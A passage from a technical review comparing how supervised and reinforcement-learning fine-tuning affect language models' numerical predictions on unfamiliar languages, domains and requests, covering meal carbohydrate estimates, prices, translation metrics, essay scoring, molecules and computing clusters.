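Language accounts for less than half of the rise in every version except the untuned 4-billion-parameter model.

Subtracting the paired gap from the five-language error gives an estimate of the error on the new meals in English. For the untuned models, this is 25.4 grams with 4 billion parameters and 26.5 grams with 8 billion. The larger model's whole advantage in the five languages therefore seems to come from better comprehension of those languages rather than better knowledge of food.

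The same subtraction helps explain why SFT fell behind. With 8 billion parameters, the estimated error on the new meals in English is 20.0 grams for SFT and 19.6 grams for the linear-reward RL model, so nearly all of SFT's disadvantage came from its larger language gap. The estimate for the RL model with the bell-shaped reward is 22.7 grams. That model was worse than SFT on the new meals in English and came out slightly ahead only because its error rose less when the language changed.

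The paired gap also indicates how much translating a description into English first could reduce the error. With a perfect translation, the 4-billion-parameter SFT model's error would fall from about 30 grams to 23. At 15 grams of carbohydrate per unit of insulin, the average dosing error would fall from 2.0 units to 1.5, which is still large. The 8-billion-parameter RL models' error would fall by less than 2 grams, and a translation that rendered the word for taro as "evening" could easily add more error than that.

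### Why the new meals were harder

The meals may have contained more carbohydrate. Hua and colleagues found that GPT-4o's error on single foods rose with the amount of carbohydrate, and the same percentage error is more grams when a meal contains more carbohydrate. Checking this would require the error from always guessing each test set's median, which Dhaliwal and colleagues do not report.

They do give ten representative examples from the five languages, with true values from 12 to 119 grams. Guessing the median of those ten, 42.6 grams, every time gives an MAE of 21.0 grams, which is lower than any model's error on the five-language test in the first table above. Ten examples are far too few to show that the models did worse than guessing, but they make it a serious possibility. That would change how we read the results, because a model that has stopped extracting anything useful from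 the text needs a different remedy from one that is being tested on larger meals.

Missing weights are another likely cause. The error they add appears in the English version too, so it counts towards the meals.

The records can also differ between countries. Some national food tables count fibre as part of carbohydrate, as the US database does, and others leave it out. The correct carbohydrate value for the same plate of beans, with the same description, could therefore differ by several grams between countries. This would be a relation shift, and better knowledge of the language would not remove it. The published results don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

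### How certain the split is

Dhaliwal and colleagues don't state which prompt they used for the paired gaps or give the English error behind each gap. If they used the confidence prompt, the share due to language would be 36% for the 4-billion-parameter SFT model and 28% for the linear-reward RL model, almost the same as before, so the conclusion about these two models doesn't depend on the prompt. For the untuned model, the share would rise from 58% to 73%.

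They give no confidence intervals either. As a rough guide, if the errors on individual meals had a standard deviation of 35 grams, the MAE over 500 descriptions would have a 95% margin of about 3 grams either way. With 4 billion parameters, the errors for the linear and bell-shaped rewards, 23.69 and 24.32 grams, would then be too close to tell apart. The difference of 6.33 grams between SFT and the linear reward would probably be real, particularly since both models answered the same questions. But this margin covers only the variation due to the choice of meals. Tuning again can also change the result. For example, small changes to the width of the bell-shaped reward moved the English error by up to 4.2 grams.

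An average over five languages may hide large differences between them, since Spanish, Italian and Portuguese have far more text on the web than Amharic. An average gap of 7.27 grams could mean about 7 grams in every language, or 2 grams in four of them and 28 in Amharic. With 100 descriptions per language, the margin for each would be about 7 grams under the same assumption, so separate figures would be precise enough to show only large differences.

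The pairs may not match exactly. GPT-4o-mini was told to write three varied descriptions in one language at a time, so the English version of a meal might state the weights while the Spanish one leaves them out. If this happened equally often in both directions, it would add noise to the gap without systematically widening or narrowing it. A stricter design would fix which details each pair includes before the descriptions are written.

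### A larger test with translated meals

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, with 2,018 non-English descriptions. They built these from GIFT foods, using GPT-4o to translate, and included at most 200 per language, so the set covers at least eleven languages. They tuned three small models (the two Qwen-3 models and a version of Google's Gemma 4) on 40,000 English descriptions.

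Their measure, macro MAE, averages the errors for carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy. The first three are in grams and energy is in kilocalories, so energy dominates. For example, errors of 10, 5 and 5 grams and 120 kilocalories average 35, and energy supplies 86% of the total. The scores can't be compared with errors in grams of carbohydrate, but they can show how the same models did on the two test sets:

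| Average of three models | English | Other languages | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 35.3 | 85.6 | 50.3 |
| SFT | 16.4 | 59.6 | 43.2 |
| Reduction from SFT | 54% | 30% | |

Tuning on English lowered the error by 26.0 points in the other languages and 18.9 points in English, but the percentage reduction was smaller in the other languages. With Dhaliwal and colleagues' plain prompt, the reduction from SFT was smaller outside English in both absolute and percentage terms, falling from 43% to 16% for the smaller model and from 38% to 15% for the larger one. In both studies, English tuning still reduced the error in other languages, but by a smaller percentage than in English.

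The new test can't show how much of the increase comes from language. Its English meals are a random sample from NutriBench, while the others come from GIFT, so the food and the records also differ. GPT-4o's translations may also name the wrong dish, or use plainer words than a local speaker would, which would make the test easier.

Tang and colleagues also found that tuning changed the language of the replies. The prompt asked for an explanation in the language of the description. By their measure, the untuned models did this for 77.3% of non-English meals and the SFT models for 1.9%. They identified English replies by phrases such as "contributes about", so they may have missed some that use other words, but the drop is too large for that to matter much. A person who can't read English could still use the number, but couldn't use the explanation to check whether the model got the foods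 and amounts right.

Their remedy is to give the SFT model's answer to the untuned model, which then writes the final reply. This restored the right language in 73.7% of cases, with an error of 63.6, only 4 points above the SFT model's own. Part of the improvement over the untuned model came from having a second attempt. When the untuned model reviewed its own answer instead, its error in the other languages fell from 85.6 to 77.4. In English, the same review raised the error slightly, from 35.3 to 36.6.

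Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger commercial model, had an error of 17.44 on the English meals, slightly worse than the tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 at 16.46. Gemini's error fell to 14.08 when its prompt included the small model's answer. Tang and colleagues did not run Gemini on the non-English meals, and Dhaliwal and colleagues tested only the two Qwen-3 models, so neither study shows how large the language gap is for the strongest models of late 2026. The larger Qwen-3 model had a smaller gap than the other for every kind of training. The gap may be smaller still in the strongest models, but two sizes from one family are weak evidence for that.

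### When the true number is a judgement

Star ratings and scores for the strength of an emotion come from people, and speakers of different languages may use the scales differently, whereas a meal contains the same amount of carbohydrate whatever language someone uses to describe it. Suppose reviewers in one country give four stars to products that reviewers elsewhere would describe in the same terms but give five. A model tuned on the second group's reviews would predict one star too many for the first group's, even if it interpreted every word correctly.

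Translating English reviews into Spanish and keeping the original stars would not reveal this error. That test measures how well the model reads Spanish, but the stars still reflect how English-speaking reviewers rate. To find the difference in rating habits, researchers would also need reviews that Spanish speakers wrote and scored themselves. The average signed error in each language would show a constant offset in ratings, which correlation alone would miss, and a small set of Spanish speakers' ratings would be enough to correct it.

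## Changes of domain

Researchers have tested changes of domain with product prices, translation scores, essay marks, molecules and computing clusters. The tests differ in how much else changes besides the subject, and two also show how much accuracy a few labelled examples from the new domain restore.

### From appliances to electronics

Dhaliwal and colleagues tuned two Qwen-3 models on 16,082 products from Amazon's appliance category. They then tested them on 3,784 other appliances and on 4,000 products drawn at random from electronics. A listing typically gives a title, a store, an average customer rating and details such as weight. The models reasoned in writing about what the product might be worth and then gave a price. The table shows the MAE in dollars:

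| Version | Appliances | Electronics | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 billion parameters** | | | |
| Untuned | 18.77 | 29.13 | 10.36 |
| SFT | 12.48 | 17.56 | 5.08 |
| RL, pass/fail reward | 14.97 | 19.02 | 4.05 |
| RL, linear reward | 12.56 | 20.47 | 7.91 |
| RL, bell-shaped reward | 14.37 | 19.17 | 4.80 |
| **8 billion parameters** | | | |
| Untuned | 18.62 | 23.36 | 4.74 |
| SFT | 11.59 | 16.88 | 5.29 |
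| RL, pass/fail reward | 15.03 | 17.25 | 2.22 |
| RL, linear reward | 12.69 | 17.01 | 4.32 |
| RL, bell-shaped reward | 13.57 | 15.79 | 2.22 |

Each error is the lower of the two from the plain and confidence prompts. Using the plain prompt throughout would change the tuned models' errors by less than 0.40 dollars.

At 4 billion parameters, SFT had the lowest error on both kinds of product. At 8 billion, the RL model with the bell-shaped reward ranked third on appliances but first on electronics. Its error on electronics was $1.09 lower than SFT's, which is probably too large a difference to come from the choice of 4,000 products, though a second training run could still reverse the order.

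The untuned models never saw the appliance examples, so the increases in their error give a rough idea of how much harder the electronics were. By that standard, tuning on appliances did little harm. Error rose less for every tuned 4-billion-parameter model than for the untuned one, and among the larger models it rose more only for SFT, by about half a dollar. The standard is rough because error rose by different amounts for the two untuned models, 10.36 and 4.74 dollars. The strongest models of late 2026 may lose even less accuracy, but Dhaliwal and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters.

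Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut the smaller model's error by 40% on electronics, compared with 34% on appliances. For the larger model, the reductions were 28% and 38%. In the meal task with the plain prompt, the benefit of SFT in other languages was only about 15%.

It is unclear what the models learned that was useful for electronics. They may have learned how brands and features affect prices, or only that most products in this dataset are cheap. The SFT example answers taught them little about the effect of brands and features. GPT-4o-mini wrote these answers after being shown the true price and told to explain it. In all three published examples, it calls the product "priced at a premium", although the prices are $22.50, $32.31 and $79.16.

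Dhaliwal and colleagues do not report the accuracy of two constant guesses that would help to settle this. If guessing the median appliance price for every electronics product beat the untuned model, much of the benefit of tuning could come from learning the general price level. If guessing the median electronics price beat the tuned models too, they would have extracted little useful information from the listings.

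They removed the most expensive tenth of the appliances but do not say whether they did the same with electronics. If they did not, and 2% of the electronics cost 500 dollars and a model predicted 60 dollars for each, those products alone would add 8.80 dollars to the MAE, more than the whole increase for any tuned model.

### Translation scores in an unfamiliar field

A translation metric takes a sentence and its translation and returns a quality score. Many metrics also compare the translation with a reference, a version by a human translator. Researchers judge a metric by how well its scores agree with those of experts, who mark the errors in each translation and deduct points, usually 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

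Most of these expert scores come from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that often reuses domains such as news. Metrics tuned on WMT scores and tested at WMT may therefore look more reliable than they would be elsewhere. In *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) argues that models that score translations without a reference are especially vulnerable to a change of domain. These models depend on scarce expert judgments, whereas translation systems can often adapt by training on large amounts of translated text.

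Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, collected about 25,000 expert judgments of translated biomedical abstracts, covering 11 translation directions and 21 systems. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs the metric orders as the experts do minus the share it orders the opposite way.

A metric's τ on biomedical text isn't directly comparable with its τ on WMT text, because the translations differ. In the biomedical data, 72% of the segments had no errors, compared with 45% at WMT. But the biomedical segments that did have errors lost 7.6 points on average, compared with 4.1 at WMT. Either difference could change τ even if the metric worked equally well on both.

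Zouhar and colleagues therefore used surface metrics as a baseline. These count the words or characters that a translation shares with the reference, and nobody has tuned them on a particular domain. The comparison is:

gain = τ of the metric − average τ of three surface metrics

It assumes that surface metrics work equally well in every domain, so that any change in their τ reflects the data. It also assumes that equal differences in τ mean equal differences in quality, so that a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 is as big an improvement as one from 0.30 to 0.35.

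The gains of the fine-tuned metrics were much smaller on biomedical text than on WMT text, and some were negative. Metrics that use a pretrained model without tuning it on expert scores showed no such drop. Metrics that prompt a large language model showed a large drop, but the cause is unclear because the training data of those models were not public.

The first assumption may not hold, since counting shared words may work better on medical abstracts than on news because medical terms have few acceptable synonyms. That would strengthen the baseline and shrink every other metric's gain over it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned metrics' own τ also fell, while every other type except the prompted metrics did better on biomedical text than on WMT text.

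To find the cause, Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET, a widely used metric that adds a small regression network to a pretrained multilingual model, and varied how long it trained on WMT scores. COMET was worse on biomedical text at every stage, so it had not lost an earlier ability to score such text. Training the underlying language model on more biomedical text didn't help COMET, although it improved a metric that uses the same model without expert scores. The weakness therefore seems to come from tuning on WMT judgments rather than from poor knowledge of medical language.

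Adding biomedical judgments to the training data did help:

| Biomedical judgments in training | τ on biomedical text | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.287 | 64.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.313 | 65.7% |
| 6,000 | 0.328 | 66.4% |

The last column is (1 + τ) / 2, which ignores ties. The first 1,000 judgments gave nearly two thirds of the improvement, and the next 5,000 gave the rest, but the total was only two more correctly ordered pairs per hundred. COMET was the best metric on biomedical text even without these judgments, so a user who switched to a surface metric because its accuracy fell less would have got less accurate scores.

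Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that earlier comparisons changed the translation systems and the annotators along with the domain. For each of three language pairs, they had the same annotators mark errors in the output of the same six systems, on news and on two technical domains that the metrics had not seen.

Most of the metrics' apparent robustness disappeared once Schmidt and colleagues took account of how often the annotators disagreed with each other. Before that adjustment, agreement reached up to 0.69 on single segments. Suppose a metric's agreement with people is 0.65 on both news and chemistry. If two people agree at 0.68 on news and 0.85 on chemistry, the metric is almost as good as a person on news but much worse than one on chemistry. On the actual chemical texts, the metrics reached 0.78 to 0.83, while people reached 0.96.

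Annotators can disagree widely about the same translation. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. Even if a metric predicted true quality perfectly, its predictions would often differ from any one annotator's scores.

### Translation scoring in 2025 and 2026

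WMT runs an annual contest to predict a numerical quality score for each segment and its translation (WMT, 2026). *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers made the 2025 texts harder by choosing passages that are difficult to translate and using longer segments. The contest covered 16 language pairs, many of them new, and the texts came from news, short stories, speech and social media.

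The contest measures agreement with people at two levels. At the segment level, a metric has to tell which translation of a passage is better. At the system level, it has to tell which translation system is better overall, so errors on single passages can cancel out. The 2026 figures are official results for eight translation directions, as *Hy-MT3* quotes them:

| | 2025, segment | 2025, system | 2026, segment | 2026, system |
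|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF, a surface metric | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMET22, tuned on older WMT scores | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| Prompted model (GPT-4.1, then Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.736 | 0.924 |

The segment-level measure changed between the two years, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

In 2025, simple character matching beat COMET22 both at comparing systems and on single segments. GPT-4.1 was the best of all at comparing systems but did poorly on single segments. Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising and have no firm explanation for it. One entry scored translations without seeing the original text, so it could not detect a mistranslation that reads well. It still reached 0.494 on the segment-level measure, slightly above GPT-4.1, which suggests that the measure itself was part of the problem.

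By 2026, prompted models led clearly on both segments and systems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.735 for segments and 0.920 for systems, almost the same as Gemini 3.6 Flash. COMET22 was barely ahead of chrF on segments and behind it on systems. COMET22's result fits the finding that metrics tuned on WMT scores lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar text, but it does not isolate the effect of domain, because difficulty, length and languages also changed. The overall scores also do not show whether the 2026 models lose accuracy in a specialist field such as chemistry.

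The human scores can also change. The 2026 annotators used a new method, judging several translations of a passage together. The same translation may therefore get a different score, which would be a relation shift. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had to prepare for this without knowing its size. Part of their task was to choose a cut-off score to separate error-free translations from flawed ones. They looked for a version of their GPT-5.4-based system whose results stayed similar over a wide range of cut-offs, even if another version did slightly better at its best cut-off. Anyone who sets a cut-off on old data and applies it in a new domain faces the same choice.

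### Essays on unfamiliar questions

A model that marks essays often learns from answers to a few questions and then has to mark answers to new ones. Researchers call this cross-prompt scoring, where "prompt" means the essay question. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) defines as:

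QWK = 1 − Σ(w × observed) / Σ(w × expected)

"Observed" is the number of essays that got score i from a person and score j from the model. "Expected" is the number that would get this combination by chance, given how often the person and the model use each score. The weight w is (i − j)² / (K − 1)², where K is the number of possible scores. On a three-level scale, a miss of one level has a weight of 0.25 and a miss of two levels a weight of 1. Perfect agreement gives a QWK of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

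Like correlation, QWK can change even when the model makes the same mistakes, because chance agreement depends on how varied the scores are. In this invented example, the model marks 100 essays in each of two groups and uses each score as often as the human marker does:

| | Varied essays | Mostly medium essays |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high scores | 20, 50, 30 | 5, 85, 10 |
| Essays with the right score | 80 | 80 |
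| Essays one level off | 20 | 20 |
| Weighted disagreement, observed | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted disagreement, expected | 24.5 | 7.4 |
| QWK | 0.80 | 0.32 |

A fall in QWK on a new essay question may therefore mean only that the answers were more alike. Also reporting the share of exact matches helps to show when this has happened.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested an open model on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The training essays answered two questions, and the test essays answered eight others. Across those eight, QWK ranged from 0.677 to 0.730, and the share of essays given the right level (low, medium or high) ranged from 76.8% to 80.5%. Differences this small between questions could easily arise by chance.

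Topic similarity made almost no difference. One training question, about choosing subjects by interest or by career, was close to a test question about broad knowledge and specialisation. On the two test questions closest to the training topics, QWK was 0.716 and exact agreement was 77.5%, compared with 0.698 and 77.9% on the other six.

This is good evidence that the topic matters little when the exam, the type of candidate and the marking standard probably stay the same. It doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost on questions other than the two it was trained on, because that would require its score on new essays about those two questions.

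Results can be far worse when general models mark essays to a standard they have not learned. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), several models scored university students' essays without tuning, and their QWK with human markers was between −0.04 and 0.02. Repeating the same request three times also often produced different rankings of the essays. The two studies differ in their essays, models and training, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the worse results. One plausible explanation is that a university teacher's standard is harder to infer from the text than the topic is.

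Training on more essay questions does not always help. *Activations as Features* (2025) trained simple linear models on the hidden states of language models and beat earlier systems at cross-prompt scoring. Leaving one troublesome question out of the training data improved performance on most of the remaining questions. The largest gain, on one question's marks for writing conventions, was 23.46%, while the largest loss was 2.81%. When the omitted question was included, the linear models had probably learned a link between text and marks that did not hold for the others.

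### New molecules and new computing clusters

Chemists often test a model on molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds, meaning the rings and the links between them. A scaffold split puts all molecules with the same scaffold into the same part of the data, so the model can't do well just by recognising molecules similar to those it was trained on. Only the inputs change, because a molecule's solubility under given conditions doesn't depend on which dataset it is in.

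Park and colleagues used scaffold splits to compare language models, which read each molecule as a string of characters, with specialised models that receive its structure directly. The table gives the RMSE:

| Method | Solubility | Energy of dissolving in water | Affinity for fat over water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-Mol, from 3D structure | 0.788 | 1.480 | 0.603 |
| D-MPNN, from atoms and bonds | 1.050 | 2.082 | 0.683 |
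| Qwen-3, examples in the prompt | 2.133 | 4.368 | 1.284 |
| Qwen-3, regression head | 0.893 | 3.460 | 0.946 |
| Qwen-3, SFT | 0.881 | 2.755 | 0.820 |
| Qwen-3, best RL version | 0.871 | 2.360 | 0.776 |

All the Qwen-3 models in the table have 4 billion parameters. The energy is in kilocalories per mole, and the other two properties are on a logarithmic scale where a difference of 1 is a factor of ten. A solubility error of 0.871 is therefore a factor of about 7, and the prompted model's error of 2.133 is a factor of about 136.

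After tuning, the language model predicted solubility better than one of the specialised models, but Uni-Mol predicted all three properties more accurately. The gap was largest for the energy of dissolving, where the best language model's error was 59% higher than Uni-Mol's. Uni-Mol uses the molecule's 3D structure, which may contain information that is hard to recover from a string. General knowledge of chemistry was not enough to predict this energy well. Three language models trained on chemical data but not tuned for these tasks had errors of 6.9 to 10.5, worse than Qwen-3 with a few examples in its prompt.

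These figures show which methods work best on new scaffolds. To measure how much the new scaffolds reduce accuracy, researchers would also need the error on a random split of the same molecules.

*Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) tests how a 60-million-parameter model that forecasts the efficiency of Google's computing clusters adapts to new clusters with a small labelled sample. Efficiency here is the work done per unit of computing resources. The input is a long text file that lists the cluster's name and location, the time, the scheduler's settings, the hardware and the jobs. Google has a simulator that can calculate the efficiency, but each run takes between 1 and 18 hours.

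The researchers treated each cluster in each month as a separate task. A model trained on eight of these tasks reached a rank correlation of 0.86 on new cases from one of them. They then tuned it on 512 examples from a task it had not seen, which took a few minutes on one processor, and it did about as well on that task. A model trained from scratch on the same 512 examples did worse, so the earlier training also helped.

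Training on more clusters substantially improved results on new clusters but made almost no difference on familiar ones. Versions of the model saved earlier in training sometimes adapted better to a new cluster, probably because later versions had become too specialised in the original clusters. Akhauri and colleagues selected the 40 clusters with the widest spread of true values, which tends to raise correlations, so the method might look weaker on clusters whose efficiency varies little.

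### What a small labelled sample recovers

The five moves change different things:

| Move | Inputs | True numbers | Link between text and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances to electronics | New products and brands | Probably a different price range | Partly new, since a feature can be worth more in one category |
| WMT texts to biomedical abstracts | New vocabulary | More perfect scores, but worse errors | Similar marking scheme, different annotators |
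| Two TOEFL questions to eight others | New topics | Same three levels | Probably the same standard |
| Known scaffolds to new ones | New molecular cores | Same properties, possibly a different range | Unchanged |
| Known clusters to new ones | New hardware and jobs | Different range of efficiency | Partly new, since local conditions differ |

A few hundred examples were enough for the computing clusters, while 6,000 biomedical judgments raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by only two percentage points. The scales differ, but there are reasons to expect a real difference. The cluster labels come from a simulator and are fairly precise, while a single expert's score of a translation is very noisy. The cluster model had also learned from other clusters how to interpret the hardware and job lists, so it mainly had to learn what was particular to the new cluster, whose name gave it no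 information beforehand.

Dhaliwal and colleagues did not add any electronics to the training data, so no such result exists for the price task. A calculation shows what the simplest use of labels, correcting the average error, could achieve there. Suppose a model's predicted prices for electronics are 10 dollars too low on average, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 dollars. With 100 labelled products, a user could estimate the average error to within about 4 dollars and add it to every prediction. But even a perfect correction would only lower the MAE from 17.9 to 16.0 dollars, because most of the error varies from product to product.

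To reduce the rest, the model has to learn which electronics are expensive, which requires examples of many kinds of product. A user who can collect 500 labels would probably do better to spread them across categories than to label 500 phone cases. Some of the labeled products also have to be kept out of training, because the error on training products would underestimate the error on new ones. If the absolute errors had a standard deviation of 15 dollars, holding back 100 products would give the MAE to within about 3 dollars, which is enough to detect a failure but not to choose between most of the tuned models in the price test.

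## How training affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning can start from the same model and the same examples and still produce models that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In the tests by Dhaliwal and colleagues, every RL version beat SFT on meals in other languages, but SFT had the smallest error on electronics at one of the two model sizes. Many researchers expect RL to do better in general, as Chu, Zhai and colleagues argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). Their slogan is now often backed by an argument with four steps:

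1. In SFT the model copies fixed answers from another source. In RL it writes its own answers, and training strengthens the good ones.
2. Most questions have many acceptable answers. RL favours those the model was already likely to give, so it changes the model less.
3. A model that has changed less keeps more of its earlier abilities, such as understanding Spanish or recognising that a limerick is not a meal.
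4. Unfamiliar inputs often require those earlier abilities.

Chu and colleagues trained an open 11-billion-parameter model to combine the values of four playing cards into a sum that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In a second task, the model learned to follow a route with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The table shows its accuracy under the new rules:

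| | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, per step | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

SFT made the model worse at the new rules. RL helped in the card game, but the gain was small and depended on repeated attempts, with a program checking each answer and letting the model try again. RL raised accuracy under the new rule by 6 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.5 points with one. A model that estimates carbohydrate gets a single attempt, because nobody at the meal knows the right answer.

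RL also needed some SFT first. Without it, the model's answers were too disorganised to receive any reward, so RL had no successful answers to reinforce. After too much SFT, RL could not restore accuracy under the new rule. The experiment therefore compares SFT alone with a moderate amount of SFT followed by RL.

### Why RL changes a model less

Suppose a model answers a question about a meal well in its own words 30% of the time, well in a fixed template 10% of the time, and badly the rest of the time. In this invented example, two kinds of training both cut the bad answers to 20%:

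| | Good, own words | Good, template | Bad | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 10% | 60% | |
| After RL | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.38 |
| After SFT on template answers | 5% | 75% | 20% | 1.00 |

The two trained models are equally accurate, but SFT moved the model much further from the original because it also taught a style. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this difference to SFT learning from target answers, while RL learns from answers sampled from the model itself.

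Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this distance predicts the loss of earlier abilities (forgetting). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. For similar gains on the new task, RL left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. The KL divergence on the new task explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting. It explained 96% in a small image-recognition network, where they could train every version to completion.

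Shenfeld and colleagues also used the image task to separate the effect of the training method from that of the training answers. The network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so they could calculate which set of correct answers was closest to the network's existing answers. SFT on that set caused even less forgetting than RL, while SFT on the answers of an RL-trained network caused about as much as RL. RL therefore usually causes less forgetting because its training answers stay close to the model's own, not because the method itself protects against it.

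Those answers may also have to be recent. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began, and the model still forgot more than it did with RL. Collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced the forgetting. Lowering the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, also reduced it, but the model then learned less of the new task.

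The meal answers that Dhaliwal and colleagues used for SFT were very different from a model's natural style. A program generated each one from a template that begins "The meal consists of" and ends with a total. If this account is right, their SFT models should have forgotten a lot.

### What varied training data can do

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that many comparisons of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) measure only whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether a newly learned ability carries over to new cases. It also points out that the studies behind the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" trained models under widely varying conditions. Chu and colleagues, for example, trained without long written reasoning.

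Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test the researchers changed the instructions so that the model had to write 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead, and the SFT model solved none of the puzzles. When they kept that prompt but accepted the old words as answers, the model solved 93%. It had learned to solve the puzzles but not to follow the prompt's move names, which had never changed in training.

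They therefore replaced the four commands with random words in each training example, so that the model had to read the instructions. They also tried example answers with written reasoning. These are the success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Usual commands | Numbers as commands | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, answers only, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 9% |
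| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Training on varied commands enabled the models to handle new instructions, but harder puzzles also required adding reasoning to the training data. Supervised fine-tuning with both changes beat reinforcement learning on every test across both games and two models, except in card games with five cards, where reinforcement learning did better with one of the models.

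This is strong evidence against the claim that SFT can only memorize, but weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL. The reasoning in the SFT examples came from another model that Lin and colleagues had already trained with RL on the same games. Their RL baseline was also poor in places. One of the two models solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles after RL.

Other researchers try to fix SFT without new examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training data for models that read images and text. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss. Ordinary SFT reduces −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The slope of this loss is proportional to 1/p, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100 and one with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 2. Multiplying each token's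 loss by its current probability removes this imbalance, and the change improved results in mathematics and programming. It might suit nutrition less well, because the correct digits for an unfamiliar food also start out improbable and the model would learn them more slowly.

Dhaliwal and colleagues' results fit the idea that uniform training examples cause much of the drop in performance on unfamiliar inputs. For prices, the SFT training answers were free prose written by GPT-4o-mini, and SFT performed well on electronics. For meals, the answers all followed one template, and SFT fell behind RL in other languages. This is only weak evidence, because a change of domain is so different from a change of language. No one has yet tested varied prompts on a numerical prediction task, or compared SFT with RL on such a task using the strongest models of late 2026.

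### Requests that have nothing to do with food

To test behaviour outside the task, Dhaliwal and colleagues gave their carbohydrate models 500 requests from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as writing a tweet without capital letters. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply treated the request as a meal and estimated its carbohydrate. The table shows how often this happened:

| Version | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
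|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 33% | 41.8% |
| SFT | 73% | 33.2% |
| RL, pass/fail reward | 1% | 12% |
| RL, linear reward | 29.2% | 16.8% |
| RL, bell-shaped reward | 7.6% | 11.2% |

SFT more than doubled the rate at 4 billion parameters, as expected from the argument for RL, but lowered it by 8.6 points at 8 billion. The improvement is probably real for these two models, because with 500 requests per model, the random choice of requests alone would produce a gap of more than about 6 points only 5% of the time. A second training run could still give a different result.

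If RL only preserved the original model's behaviour, the smaller model should have stayed near 33%. It did with the linear reward, but with the pass/fail reward it improved to 1%. RL on meals must have changed how the model handled other requests, and the experiment doesn't show why.

A low rate also doesn't mean the replies were good. The judge accepted any reply that did not invent a meal, including a refusal or a carbohydrate value of −1, which the prompt allowed when the answer was unknown. When asked for the limerick about a Zelda fan, the untuned 8-billion-parameter model returned only −1, which the judge accepted. The judge also accepted the reply from the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the pass/fail reward, which repeated the request and then wrote a limerick that ended with "a sword made of chocolate fry".

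### The penalty for giving no number

The linear reward may have done worse because of how it treated missing answers. A reply without a readable number got −500, compared with 0 under the other two rewards. For a meal with 40 grams of carbohydrate, the rewards would be:

| Reply | Linear | Bell-shaped, share of maximum | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 grams | −5 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 100 grams | −60 | 0.00 | 0 |
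| No number | −500 | 0 | 0 |

Under the linear reward, a very inaccurate guess scores 440 points more than giving no number, whereas under the bounded rewards it scores no more. Typical errors were about 11 grams, so a single missing number could affect training far more than any ordinary difference between two estimates. The model could therefore learn to produce a number whatever the input. All the training inputs were meals, so nothing in training would have limited this behaviour to food.

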